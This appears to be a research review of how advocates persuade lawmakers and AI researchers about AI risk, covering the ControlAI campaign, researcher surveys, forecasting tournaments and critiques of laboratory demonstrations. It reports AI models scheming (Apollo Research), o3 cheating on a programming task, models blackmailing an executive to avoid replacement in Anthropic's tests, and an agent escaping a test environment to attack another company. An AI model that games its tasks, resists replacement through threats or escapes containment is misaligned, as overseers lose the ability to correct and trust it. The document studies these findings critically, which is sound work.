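Other parts of the briefing introduce unfamiliar ideas. Lawmakers were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs a model to deceive people or resist shutdown. García Martínez uses the phrase "AI is grown, not built" to explain that developers train models on data and don't fully understand the result. She wants lawmakers to remember the phrase because they will have to explain their support to others. She explains how AI systems work before mentioning that they can scheme, following Yudkowsky's advice on inferential distance.

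Her laboratory example is a 2024 study by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The study found that leading models could scheme, meaning secretly pursue a goal their developers would not want. She can show the main results in a video of under two minutes, and she often mentions that *The Times* covered the study. In many of the tests, the researchers had told the model to pursue a particular goal at all costs. A technically informed skeptic may object to that, so the speaker should mention it first.

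Some lawmakers reject the argument because of an unstated assumption. One said that if a company's AI posed unacceptable risks, "the board will stop it." García Martínez recommends asking whether boards always prevent harm. Most people recognize that they do not, so the question opens the assumption to discussion. But boards do stop some bad projects, so the lawmaker still needs a reason to think they would fail in this case, such as pressure from a competitor about to release a similar model.

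She also meets people who have not been impressed by AI. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones!" Others doubt that a government that couldn't keep harmful videos off the internet could control something more powerful. She replies that this is a reason to act before companies release the technology.

The meeting ends with a request, but García Martínez began mentioning possible actions earlier after one lawmaker interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Signing the statement is an easy first step, and supporters can later ask questions in Parliament or sponsor a debate.

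### What a signature shows

The short statement first notes that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called for the world to make extinction risk from AI a priority. It then says that specialized AI benefits science, medicine and growth, but that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. Finally, it asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems.

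The first part is true whether or not the signatory fears extinction. In the second, signatories make their own claim about security, but someone who thinks superintelligence is a century away could accept it. The third gives Labour members a reason to sign that has little to do with the evidence, because the promise comes from their own manifesto. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, used that promise to argue for regulation in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025).

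Some signatories believe the warning. Sobel wrote an article for PoliticsHome in which he called superintelligent AI a national security threat, in his own words, and urged the government to act while it still could. The article is good evidence of his views, but not of the other signatories' views. Nobody appears to have asked them for a probability before and after the briefing.

García Martínez counts signatures because praise from lawmakers means little. They are polite and will not tell a visitor that the meeting was a waste of time. But politeness can also affect whether they sign, since two ControlAI staff usually attend the meeting and ask for the signature.

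The campaign also had no control group, so it cannot show how many lawmakers would have signed without a briefing. In Zelizer's trial, legislators who weren't briefed on a bill cosponsored it more than half as often as those who were. ControlAI could measure this by asking all lawmakers to sign at the start and then briefing them in random order. Those still waiting would serve as the control group.

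Lawmakers who agree to a 45-minute briefing from a campaign group are probably more open to its argument than those who don't reply. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) says the group contacted all UK lawmakers. By lgonza's estimate, about 8.9% of them have signed. This figure is a better guide than 48.5% to the share of lawmakers a similar campaign might win over, although it includes lawmakers who were never briefed.

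The campaign disproved the prediction that nobody would sign, but without a control group it doesn't show that mentioning extinction helped. A milder statement might have attracted 200 signatures, or it might have seemed too unimportant to sign. García Martínez also changed parts of the pitch as she learned what worked, so the results don't show which parts mattered.

### The comparison with other campaigns

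lgonza and a co-author compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and conclude that it was among the fastest at recruiting lawmakers. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group whose founders include ControlAI staff, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They disclose this conflict of interest, and publish enough detail for readers to check their reasoning. Four of the campaigns sought named support from national legislators in roughly comparable ways:

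| Campaign | Supporters | Time | Supporters per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 lawmakers, about 46 of them MPs | 16 months | 94 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 MPs and 54 peers | 5.5 years | 45 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate change law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 |

ControlAI's lead over the People's Pledge depends on which legislators are counted and from what date. The People's Pledge total consists entirely of MPs, while ControlAI's includes 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures and about as many peers as MPs. ControlAI recruited about 35 MPs a year. Its overall rate of 94 legislators a year covers 16 months beginning in December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September of that year. Counting from September lowers the overall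 rate to about 75 a year.

The comparison also puts ControlAI at about 31 supporters a year for each full-time member of its parliamentary staff. By the same article's estimate, Zero Hour had one or two such staff, so its figure is between 22 and 45. That range is too wide to show which campaign was more efficient.

ControlAI had a harder subject. The People's Pledge had a wealthy chairman and widespread public support, and Boris Johnson signed it within ten days. When ControlAI started, the only sitting legislator lgonza could find who had signed a statement about extinction from AI was Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of the US Congress. But ControlAI has yet to change a law, while the Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act of 2008 and the People's Pledge contributed to the EU referendum.

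### From signatures to a bill

Lawmakers' later actions are stronger evidence than their signatures because the actions took more effort. On 8 January 2026, the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax opened a debate by citing MI5's warning about AI that evades human control (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Three weeks later, the Labour peer Lord Hunt asked the government about an international moratorium on superintelligent AI and thanked ControlAI for its support.

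Hunt began with points his listeners would welcome. According to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, he congratulated the government on a new AI program and said he was "no Luddite" before turning to the risks.

In March, 11 MPs from three parties backed Sobel's amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment, which ControlAI helped draft, would let the government order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. On 8 September, Sobel introduced a separate bill to ban superintelligence, under a rule that lets MPs make a short case for a new law. ControlAI wrote this bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. It would create criminal offenses and require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

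Sobel appealed to sovereignty as well as safety. He told MPs that Britain needed to "take back control," a slogan from the campaign to leave the European Union, and called superintelligent AI a potential "rogue power stationed inside our data centres." The Commons agenda that day also included the Falkland Islands, Israel and Palestine, online safety and a health bill, according to UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026).

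Within days, more than 70 MPs and peers had signed a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the ban. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. In May, 93 MPs and peers had supported ControlAI's milder statement. If most of the letter's signatories came from that group, roughly three quarters of the group went on to back a much stronger demand, which would suggest that many of them meant what they had signed in May.

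The government refused to support the bill, and bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support. It was considering narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). A month later, it was still struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should cover (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). In November, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru was preparing to lead what Davies called the first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*).

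ControlAI clearly influenced several of these proposals, since it wrote or helped write them. Its effect on Parliament's general interest in AI is harder to judge, because alarming events were also making news. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that an AI agent had escaped a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Baroness Berger, who leads the campaign in the Lords, cited the attack in an interview for *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026). She also complained that Britain relied completely on American and Chinese models, a worry that does not depend on superintelligence.

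Other lawmakers have called for AI regulation for different reasons. Parliament's human rights committee called for a comprehensive AI law in September, according to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026). In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs argued that people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it, and that recent incidents had damaged that trust. They said the law lacks, among other things, independent checks on companies' safety claims and a power to stop dangerous AI. A legislator who cares mainly about economic growth can therefore support some of the same measures as someone worried about extinction.

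### Accounts from Congress and Canada

ControlAI has used the same approach in North America. In about nine months, one staff member met 100 Canadian lawmakers, and slightly more than one full-time employee in the United States met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices. These meeting counts do not show how many people changed their minds. De Simone, a lobbyist for PauseAI US, which wants to pause the development of advanced AI, reports meeting with 16 congressional offices from both parties.

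Andrea says ControlAI's work led to a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where he and other campaigners testified. One witness told a committee that Canada could play "whack-a-mole with current AI impacts" or prepare for a larger crisis, and favored preparing in a way that would also deal with current risks (House of Commons of Canada, 2026). This approach gave members who cared about existing harms a reason to keep listening, without hiding the larger concern.

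American advocates also describe lawmakers who lacked basic information. García Martínez quotes one advocate, writing as Mass_Driver, who in December 2024 met with at least five congressional offices that were surprised to learn that whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. A fact like this is easy to check and suggests an obvious remedy.

Ted Lieu's case shows that a legislator can worry about advanced AI without being convinced that it needs strict regulation. He signed the 2023 extinction statement and said that advanced AI had "freaked" him out. A year later, as co-chair of the House's AI task force, he was unconvinced that Congress needed to crack down on it. He told Politico that fear alone was not enough and that he wanted a specific danger to legislate against (*In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*). A speaker who has persuaded a legislator to worry still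 has to explain how the harm would happen and which part of it a law could prevent.

Members of Congress also bring their own concerns. At a House roundtable in April 2026, one worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, another about AI pornography made from people's likenesses, and a third about military AI that might refuse on moral grounds to take lethal action. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes the discussion as turning "toward the existential." The third concern is close to alignment risk, so a speaker could start with that example rather than with extinction.

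### How much to say, and when

Campaigners disagree about whether to tell lawmakers their worst fears about AI. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares argues that they should, without apology. He thinks listeners notice when speakers are embarrassed by their beliefs, and then take those beliefs less seriously. At one dinner, he encouraged guests to tell an elected official what really worried them, and the boldest reply was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official said he was much more worried that superintelligence would wipe out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

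The story shows that cautious speakers can underestimate their listeners, but it is weak evidence about persuading skeptics because the official was already worried. Soares's other evidence is the praise he received for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Of seven national security professionals they approached for an endorsement, five praised it strongly, one gave qualified support and one had no time to read it. Most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised it privately would not do so publicly. Soares acknowledges that the evidence is selective.

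Soares and a friend also drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file safety reports. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, but the governor vetoed it. The friend, who had helped write the bill, thought a milder version might have become law. Soares thought politicians had mistaken the bill for an attempt by established companies to shut out competitors, because nobody who expected extinction would ask only for annual reports. He admits that the outcome fitted both explanations. Critics reply that a stricter bill would have given its opponents more to attack.

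Critics also object to the advice to treat the danger as obvious. A listener who doesn't find it obvious may think the speaker hasn't considered their doubts. Soares has since said that he does not want speakers to condescend or pretend to be more certain than they are. He uses "courage" to mean saying what one believes. A speaker who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% can state that figure plainly and explain why it is high enough to justify action.

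Soares suggests asking dismissive listeners what they know that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies do not. This could easily fail with a well-read skeptic, who can name eminent researchers on the other side, such as LeCun. García Martínez more cautiously advises speakers to say how certain they are and to admit when a question is outside their expertise, because in Parliament "confidence is cheap and often suspect."

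Other campaigners would start with lost jobs, deepfakes or terrorists who use AI to make weapons, because these problems are more familiar. When Trippenbach and colleagues asked Americans what would move them to act, messages about jobs and children did better than messages about extinction. A lawmaker who starts with deepfakes may also learn enough about AI to consider larger risks later.

In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares objects that this approach misleads people if the speaker's real fear is extinction. Listeners may sense that something is wrong and stop trusting the speaker. Those who believe the speaker may choose the wrong remedy, such as a law against deepfakes, which would not stop anyone from building superintelligence. He also doubts that there is time to introduce the subject over several years.

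These objections apply to hiding the main concern, but not to explaining it in stages. A speaker who starts with METR's record of o3 cheating and reaches loss of control 20 minutes later hasn't concealed anything. ControlAI's briefings are similar, mentioning extinction early but explaining how AI systems work before discussing scheming. Leaving extinction for a later meeting is harder to judge. It could be honest if the speaker makes no secret of the larger concern and answers truthfully when asked, but not if the speaker misleadingly presents deepfakes as the main danger.

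ControlAI's rule is to give every party the same message. García Martínez warns that lawmakers will notice if a group tells Labour one thing and the Conservatives another, and will stop trusting it. She had expected the parties to respond differently, but found that a lawmaker's background in computer science or experience with environmental problems affected the meeting more than party did. She can still choose examples that suit the listener, as long as she doesn't change the claim. The rule may be harder to follow in the United States, where the president's position on AI gives some legislators a partisan reason to reject the message.

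The campaign's statement asks for binding regulation, but as lawmakers learned more, ControlAI talked to them more directly about prohibiting superintelligence. Someone who signed the statement in 2025 did not endorse prohibition by doing so, and ControlAI would risk the loss of trust that García Martínez warns about if it counted that signature as support for a ban.

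## Surveys and interviews with engineers and AI researchers

Many of the engineers and researchers who build AI systems doubt that alignment risk deserves much attention, even though they can check the technical evidence for themselves, while lawmakers mostly have to trust someone else's reading of it. When interviewers ask what would interest them, some engineers and researchers say they want examples from existing systems, preferably explained by people in their own field. Such examples were rare in 2022, when researchers first gave this answer, but they are common now.

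### Eight introductions to AI safety

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine learning researchers to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. They chose the researchers at random from people who had published at three leading conferences. The researchers rated each introduction from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

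The researchers' favorite was "More Is Different for AI," a series of blog posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, followed by a talk by Gates and an essay by the language researcher Sam Bowman. An essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard ranked near the bottom, and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI ranked last, although people who already worked on AI safety thought highly of both. In their comments, the researchers asked for empirical evidence and for authors who worked on AI. Some disliked philosophical arguments and the emphasis on existential risk.

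Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment, however, and make no explicit claim about existential risk. Critics of the study pointed out that researchers may have liked the posts because they contained so little to dispute. An article on an unrelated subject could have won by the same measure. Gates and Burns also didn't ask whether anyone's estimate of the risk had changed, and Coppock's experiments on political messages found that people often give poor ratings to evidence that still shifts their views. One critic guessed that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt's posts and carry on as before, while someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment is a real field of research.

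That talk is the best evidence against the critics' explanation, because it dealt with alignment and existential risk throughout and still finished near the top. It described what other machine learning researchers had said about the subject, so it could address the objections its audience was most likely to have. But participants knew Gates was running the study, which may have made them kinder, although Gates found them quite willing to criticize.

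The authors' reputations may also have influenced the ratings. The same argument might seem insightful from a respected engineer and speculative from a philosopher. Gates and Burns did not swap the names on the texts to test this. All 28 people also went through the eight introductions in a specified order, so an early one could have affected how they rated later ones.

### What 97 researchers said in interviews

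Gates had learned about those objections by interviewing 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Nearly all had submitted papers to one of two leading conferences. Gates presented the central argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. At some point in the conversation, 55 researchers accepted the argument, while 40 never did.

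Some of those who rejected the argument expected ordinary AI development to solve the problem. Some thought designers would not give a system such a badly chosen objective, or that testing would catch any fault before release. Others said perfect alignment was unnecessary, or that people have alignment problems too and society still functions.

A speaker can now answer some of these objections with evidence that did not exist in 2022. METR's record of o3 cheating on its programming task shows that training can produce behavior that neither the designers nor the users wanted. The case is weaker evidence against the objection about testing, because METR's testers caught the cheating. An engineer who trusts testing will want to know how often testers miss something, and answering that requires a different kind of study.

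Many researchers also assumed that somebody else, such as the leading companies or the government, was dealing with the problem. Some of those who didn't want to work on alignment said they would first need to see examples of the problem in current systems. Those who might have been interested wanted a specific research question.

Gates contacted the researchers again five or six months later. Of those who replied, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said they had done something new at work because of it. By comparison, the short readings in Field's survey had no clear effect on anyone. A long conversation gives the interviewer time to find out which step of the argument a person doubts, as with the conversations about conspiracy theories. Some researchers reconsidered even during the interview. Thirty said at some point that AGI would never arrive, but nine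 of them also estimated when it might.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. Few people replied to Gates's initial emails, and those who did were likely to be friendlier than average. Gates skipped some questions when a participant seemed frustrated, and one person classified most of the answers without systematic checks. The study had no control group, and participants reported any "lasting effect" themselves, without indicating how far their estimate of the risk moved or in which direction.

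### Three explanations for researchers' doubts

Field suspects that much of the skepticism among AI experts comes from unfamiliarity with alignment research. The least concerned of the 111 experts in the survey were also the least familiar with alignment concepts, such as scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among experts who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

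The relationship between familiarity and skepticism is weaker than those two percentages suggest. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers (the square of the correlation). This suggests that explaining the concepts would not be enough to resolve the skepticism.

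Selection could produce much of even this weak correlation. About 9% of Field's respondents were AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that hosted the project. When asked whether people overstate catastrophic risks, on a five-point scale where 1 is strong disagreement, they averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. These researchers may well have learned the vocabulary because they were already worried about the risk, and ten or so such people would create a correlation in the whole sample even if the vocabulary hadn't changed their minds.

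A much larger survey gives more direct evidence against ignorance as the main explanation. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 5%. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, the median was also 5% among people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of AI smarter than humans, so researchers new to the question were apparently no more dismissive than the rest.

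Someone who has hardly considered the question may answer 5% to mean only that the outcome seems unlikely but not impossible. If so, learning more could raise some people's estimates and lower others', leaving the median unchanged. But Gates's interviews support the same conclusion as the survey. Of the 55 researchers who accepted the alignment argument, 30 had not heard of AI alignment before.

A researcher's field also seems to matter. In the interviews, researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning were more likely to accept the alignment argument than those in computer vision and language processing. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for certain results, and researchers in that field have often seen a system earn its reward in an unwanted way, which may make the argument familiar to them. However, the groups were small, and people choose their own fields, so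 the work itself may not explain the difference.

Some skeptics may also have studied the argument and found it unconvincing. Among Field's respondents who knew about instrumental convergence, 29% still expected future AI systems to be tools with no goals of their own, compared with 41% of those who did not know about it. None of the ten self-described experts at the Harvard event raised their estimate of the risk after hearing Soares.

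All three explanations therefore have some support, and a speaker cannot tell from a person's doubt which one applies. Someone who has never heard of instrumental convergence needs an introduction to it, but the same introduction would irritate an engineer who rejected the idea years ago and can say why.

### What the large surveys measure

Campaigners and skeptics have argued for years about the 5% median, which is probably the most quoted figure in briefings on AI risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to answer the questions because he objected to their framing. If many skeptics did the same, the survey would overstate researchers' concern.

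To prevent this, AI Impacts, which ran the survey, mentioned only the future of AI progress in its invitation and paid participants. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. A tiny informal poll suggested that perhaps 10% of nonparticipants had stayed away because of their opinions. Since 85% of the researchers contacted did not take part, that would be about 8.5% of everyone contacted. Even if all of them would have answered zero, the median would still be 5%, provided the other nonparticipants resembled the respondents.

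On the version of the question quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the average answer was 16.2%, much higher than the median, because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. Grace and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. A speaker can therefore make the same survey sound reassuring or alarming by choosing which number to quote.

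A University College London survey seems to show much less concern about existential risk. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers, of whom 3,718 answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) or jobs (7.1%).

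The two results are compatible. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance could still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. Respondents to the UCL question had to choose one worry, so the low share who chose extinction does not show that researchers think the risk is negligible. Participants in the Seismic Foundation's test faced a similar constraint, since they had to choose one message.

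The 3.4% figure also depends on how finely the UCL team divided the answers. It used about 50 categories, including separate ones for alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1%). Adding these to existential risk gives at most 12%, a little more than malicious use. But a fair comparison would also combine the categories related to misuse, and nearly a quarter of the answers concerned some form of misuse or overuse.

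O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL argue that asking AI researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. AI Impacts, which runs a survey of this kind, agrees that the forecasts are not very reliable. It replies that they disprove a common belief that nobody who works on AI is worried, and that any AI policy relies on guesses about the future anyway. The response rate was 15% for the AI Impacts survey and 7.6% for the UCL survey. The UCL figure counts everyone who started the survey, but the answers the team analyzed came from about 4% of those invited.

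The UCL result about hype may be the most useful one for someone preparing a talk to engineers. Of the researchers who did not think AGI was inevitable, 10% named hype as their main worry, compared with 2% of those who did. People who worked in companies also mentioned it more often than academics. Listeners with this worry could easily take a warning about superintelligence as more hype. Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment, but also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so accepting that AGI will arrive does not necessarily make people cautious.

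The UCL team collected its answers in June and July 2024. As Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) points out, this was before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Newer surveys suggest more alarm:

| Survey | When | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Probability of extinction or similar | Median of 5% |
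| O'Donovan and colleagues | Mid-2024 | The one thing that worries you most | 3.4% named existential risk |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Late 2025 | Probability of catastrophe from each of 24 risks by 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of them |

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts over three rounds using the Delphi method, in which participants normally see a summary of the group's answers before revising their own. The experts gave 18 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as usual. With practical safeguards, that number fell to five, including AI systems with dangerous capabilities. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A severe cyberattack might pass the financial threshold without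 threatening humanity's survival, so these figures are not comparable with the 5% median for extinction.

In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Two years earlier, 87% of the UCL respondents had thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. The two surveys had different respondents and questions, so they don't establish that researchers changed their minds. Someone can believe that AI is good on balance and still want its development to slow down. A researcher may also want a slowdown because of lost jobs or cyberattacks, without accepting the argument about misaligned goals.

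### Months of argument between skeptics and the concerned

Surveys record people's existing views. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, has twice brought skeptics and worried experts together to see whether argument would reduce their disagreement.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 people, including 89 superforecasters, who had a record of unusually accurate predictions on other subjects. The rest were mostly experts on particular risks. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, and could win prizes for persuasive arguments. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The two groups' forecasts had moved only a little closer together over months of discussion.

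One possible reason was that participants had not engaged seriously enough with the other side. In 2023 the institute therefore organized a smaller adversarial collaboration, a study that people who disagree design or carry out together. It recruited 11 people who were skeptical of AI risk, mostly superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. For eight weeks they read one another's arguments, questioned experts and looked for the source of their disagreement. Their median estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 hardly converged:

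| Group | Before | After | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | Multiplied by 1.2 |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | Multiplied by 0.75 |

The last column is useful because percentage points make the skeptics look immovable. Someone who starts at 0.1% can accept a good deal of evidence and still give a very low estimate. A test result ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not would raise that person's estimate only to about 1%. A second, equally strong and independent result would raise it to about 9%. But even measured in odds, the skeptics moved less than the concerned group, who became less worried.

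The participants largely agreed about what AI would be able to do by 2030. They differed mainly about the longer term and in their starting assumptions. Skeptics regarded human extinction as an extraordinary claim that needed strong evidence, and expected change to come slowly enough for people to respond. The concerned group thought that building something more capable than people was itself extraordinary, and that anyone who expected it to go well had the burden of proof.

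When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of very bad outcomes, the two groups' median estimates were much closer, at roughly 30% and 40%. A speaker who hears "0.1%" may therefore be talking to someone who takes the danger seriously but expects it to come later or to fall short of extinction. Evidence about the speed of progress would be more relevant to that person than another explanation of why AI might seek power.

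The institute also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's estimates. One of the best was whether independent testers would find, before 2030, that AI systems could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Participants predicted that the answer would close only about a twentieth of the gap on average. People may be poor judges of how they will react to news, but if these participants were right, a speaker should not expect any single test result to settle the disagreement.

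Some of the tournament's short-term questions have since been answered. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in the summer of 2025, so both groups had underestimated progress. A skeptic whose low estimate of the risk depends on slow progress has reason to raise it. However, when the institute compared participants' short-term accuracy with their long-term estimates, the more accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about AI, so a good short-term record gives little reason to trust a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk.

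In 2025 the institute began regularly surveying a standing panel of AI experts, which should eventually show whether individual experts change their minds as AI advances. An early result shows how easily such surveys can mislead. The institute asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress, and the average prediction was 23%. The institute first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after a critic pointed out the difference.

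People worried about AI risk have not visibly moved toward the skeptics' view either. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The concerned group in the collaboration, made up of different people, had started at the same median.

### What researchers cited in 2026

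In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. It warns of "a real risk" that capabilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

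Some of them explained why they had signed, mostly citing things they had seen for themselves. Dawn Song referred to tests in which AI agents found and exploited weaknesses in real software. Stephanie Chan, who had worked on AI for a decade, wrote that its progress surprised her every few months even though she kept updating her predictions. John Schulman, whose essay on alignment had ranked in the middle of Gates and Burns's list, hoped the statement would help show that others also saw a possible need for coordination.

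These reasons resemble the evidence from existing systems that researchers asked for in 2022. But they are mostly about how capable AI has become and how fast it is improving, which supports only part of the argument for alignment risk. The statement's signatories also request only the tools for a pause, which an engineer whose employer is competing with other companies can support more easily than a pause itself. As with ControlAI's statement, the list of names does not show how many signatories had ever been skeptics.

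Paul Christiano has worked on alignment for many years and was not a skeptic. A talk he gave in 2019 was among the introductions that Gates and Burns tested. In September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term," according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). A skeptical engineer may reasonably discount this, because a person who already expects danger needs less evidence to become more alarmed. A similar statement from one of the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration would be far more informative.

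### The dispute over laboratory demonstrations

Researchers who want evidence from existing systems are often shown a laboratory demonstration. The best known is a set of tests, published by Anthropic in 2025, that gave AI models control of email at a fictional firm. In the main scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Models from several developers often threatened to expose the affair unless the executive canceled the replacement. Anthropic acknowledged that it had deliberately left the models few other options and that it knew of no such behavior in real use.

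This is a vivid counterexample for a listener who doubts that AI could resist shutdown. Many technical skeptics react the opposite way, because they see a program trained to continue stories continuing one whose next scene was obvious.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) makes a careful version of this criticism. It compares research into whether AI systems can scheme with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Some of the ape researchers reported that chimpanzees could combine signs into sentences. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee he had helped to train, and concluded that Nim was largely imitating his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes, and had no clear theory of what would count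 as language. The paper finds similar habits in research on scheming.

The critics seem to know and care about AI risk. Summerfield and colleagues published the paper through the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models for dangerous behavior. They accept that the question deserves study but object to how researchers study it.

One reply is that some tests are only meant to check whether a model ever breaks a rule. If a company says its model always follows certain rules, a single violation refutes the claim, however strange the circumstances, and no control group is needed. An engineer who crashes a program with an absurd input has likewise found a bug. But a single violation doesn't show how often the behavior would occur or what causes it, and a speaker warning a minister usually needs to make claims about both.

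Another reply is that it makes no difference to the executive whether the model wanted to survive or was playing a part, because a model with access to a company's email could send the threat either way. That is a good reason to take the behavior seriously, but predicting it still requires knowing why it happens. If models are following cues in a story, removing the cues might solve much of the problem. If they have learned to protect their ability to pursue a goal, the behavior should also appear in undramatic situations and become more effective as models improve.

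Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether its situation was real or a test. The model resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. This is evidence against the view that models misbehave only because they recognize a fictional scene. It is not conclusive, because the model's written conclusion may not reflect what determined its behavior, and Anthropic did not assign the conclusions at random.

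Testers can answer many of the complaints by changing what they report:

| Complaint | What the report can include |
|---|---|
| The scenario was contrived | The full instructions, and results from versions without the threat or the pressure |
| The evidence is an anecdote | The number of runs, and how many of them showed the behavior |
| The description makes the model sound human | What the model wrote and did, in neutral words and separate from any interpretation |
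| There was no clear hypothesis | A prediction made before the test, including the result that would count against it |

These practices should also make a demonstration more persuasive. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that alignment risk is serious, and trusts the report to be accurate. She expects the test to show blackmail 90% of the time if the risk is serious, but 80% of the time even if it is not, because the scenario strongly encourages it. By Bayes' rule, the result raises her estimate only to 5.6%. If control versions of the test convince her that blackmail would appear just 30% of the time if the risk were not serious, the same result raises her estimate to almost 14%.

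Nobody seems to have tested this on engineers. It would be simple to give one group of researchers a dramatic account of a demonstration and another group a plain account with the control results, then compare their estimates. Until someone does, a speaker with a technical audience has good reason to begin with a case that needs no invented story, such as o3's cheating on an ordinary programming task. The speaker can then present the blackmail tests along with Anthropic's own statement of their limits, since engineers are likely to look for those limits anyway.

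## Executives and governments after warnings and accidents

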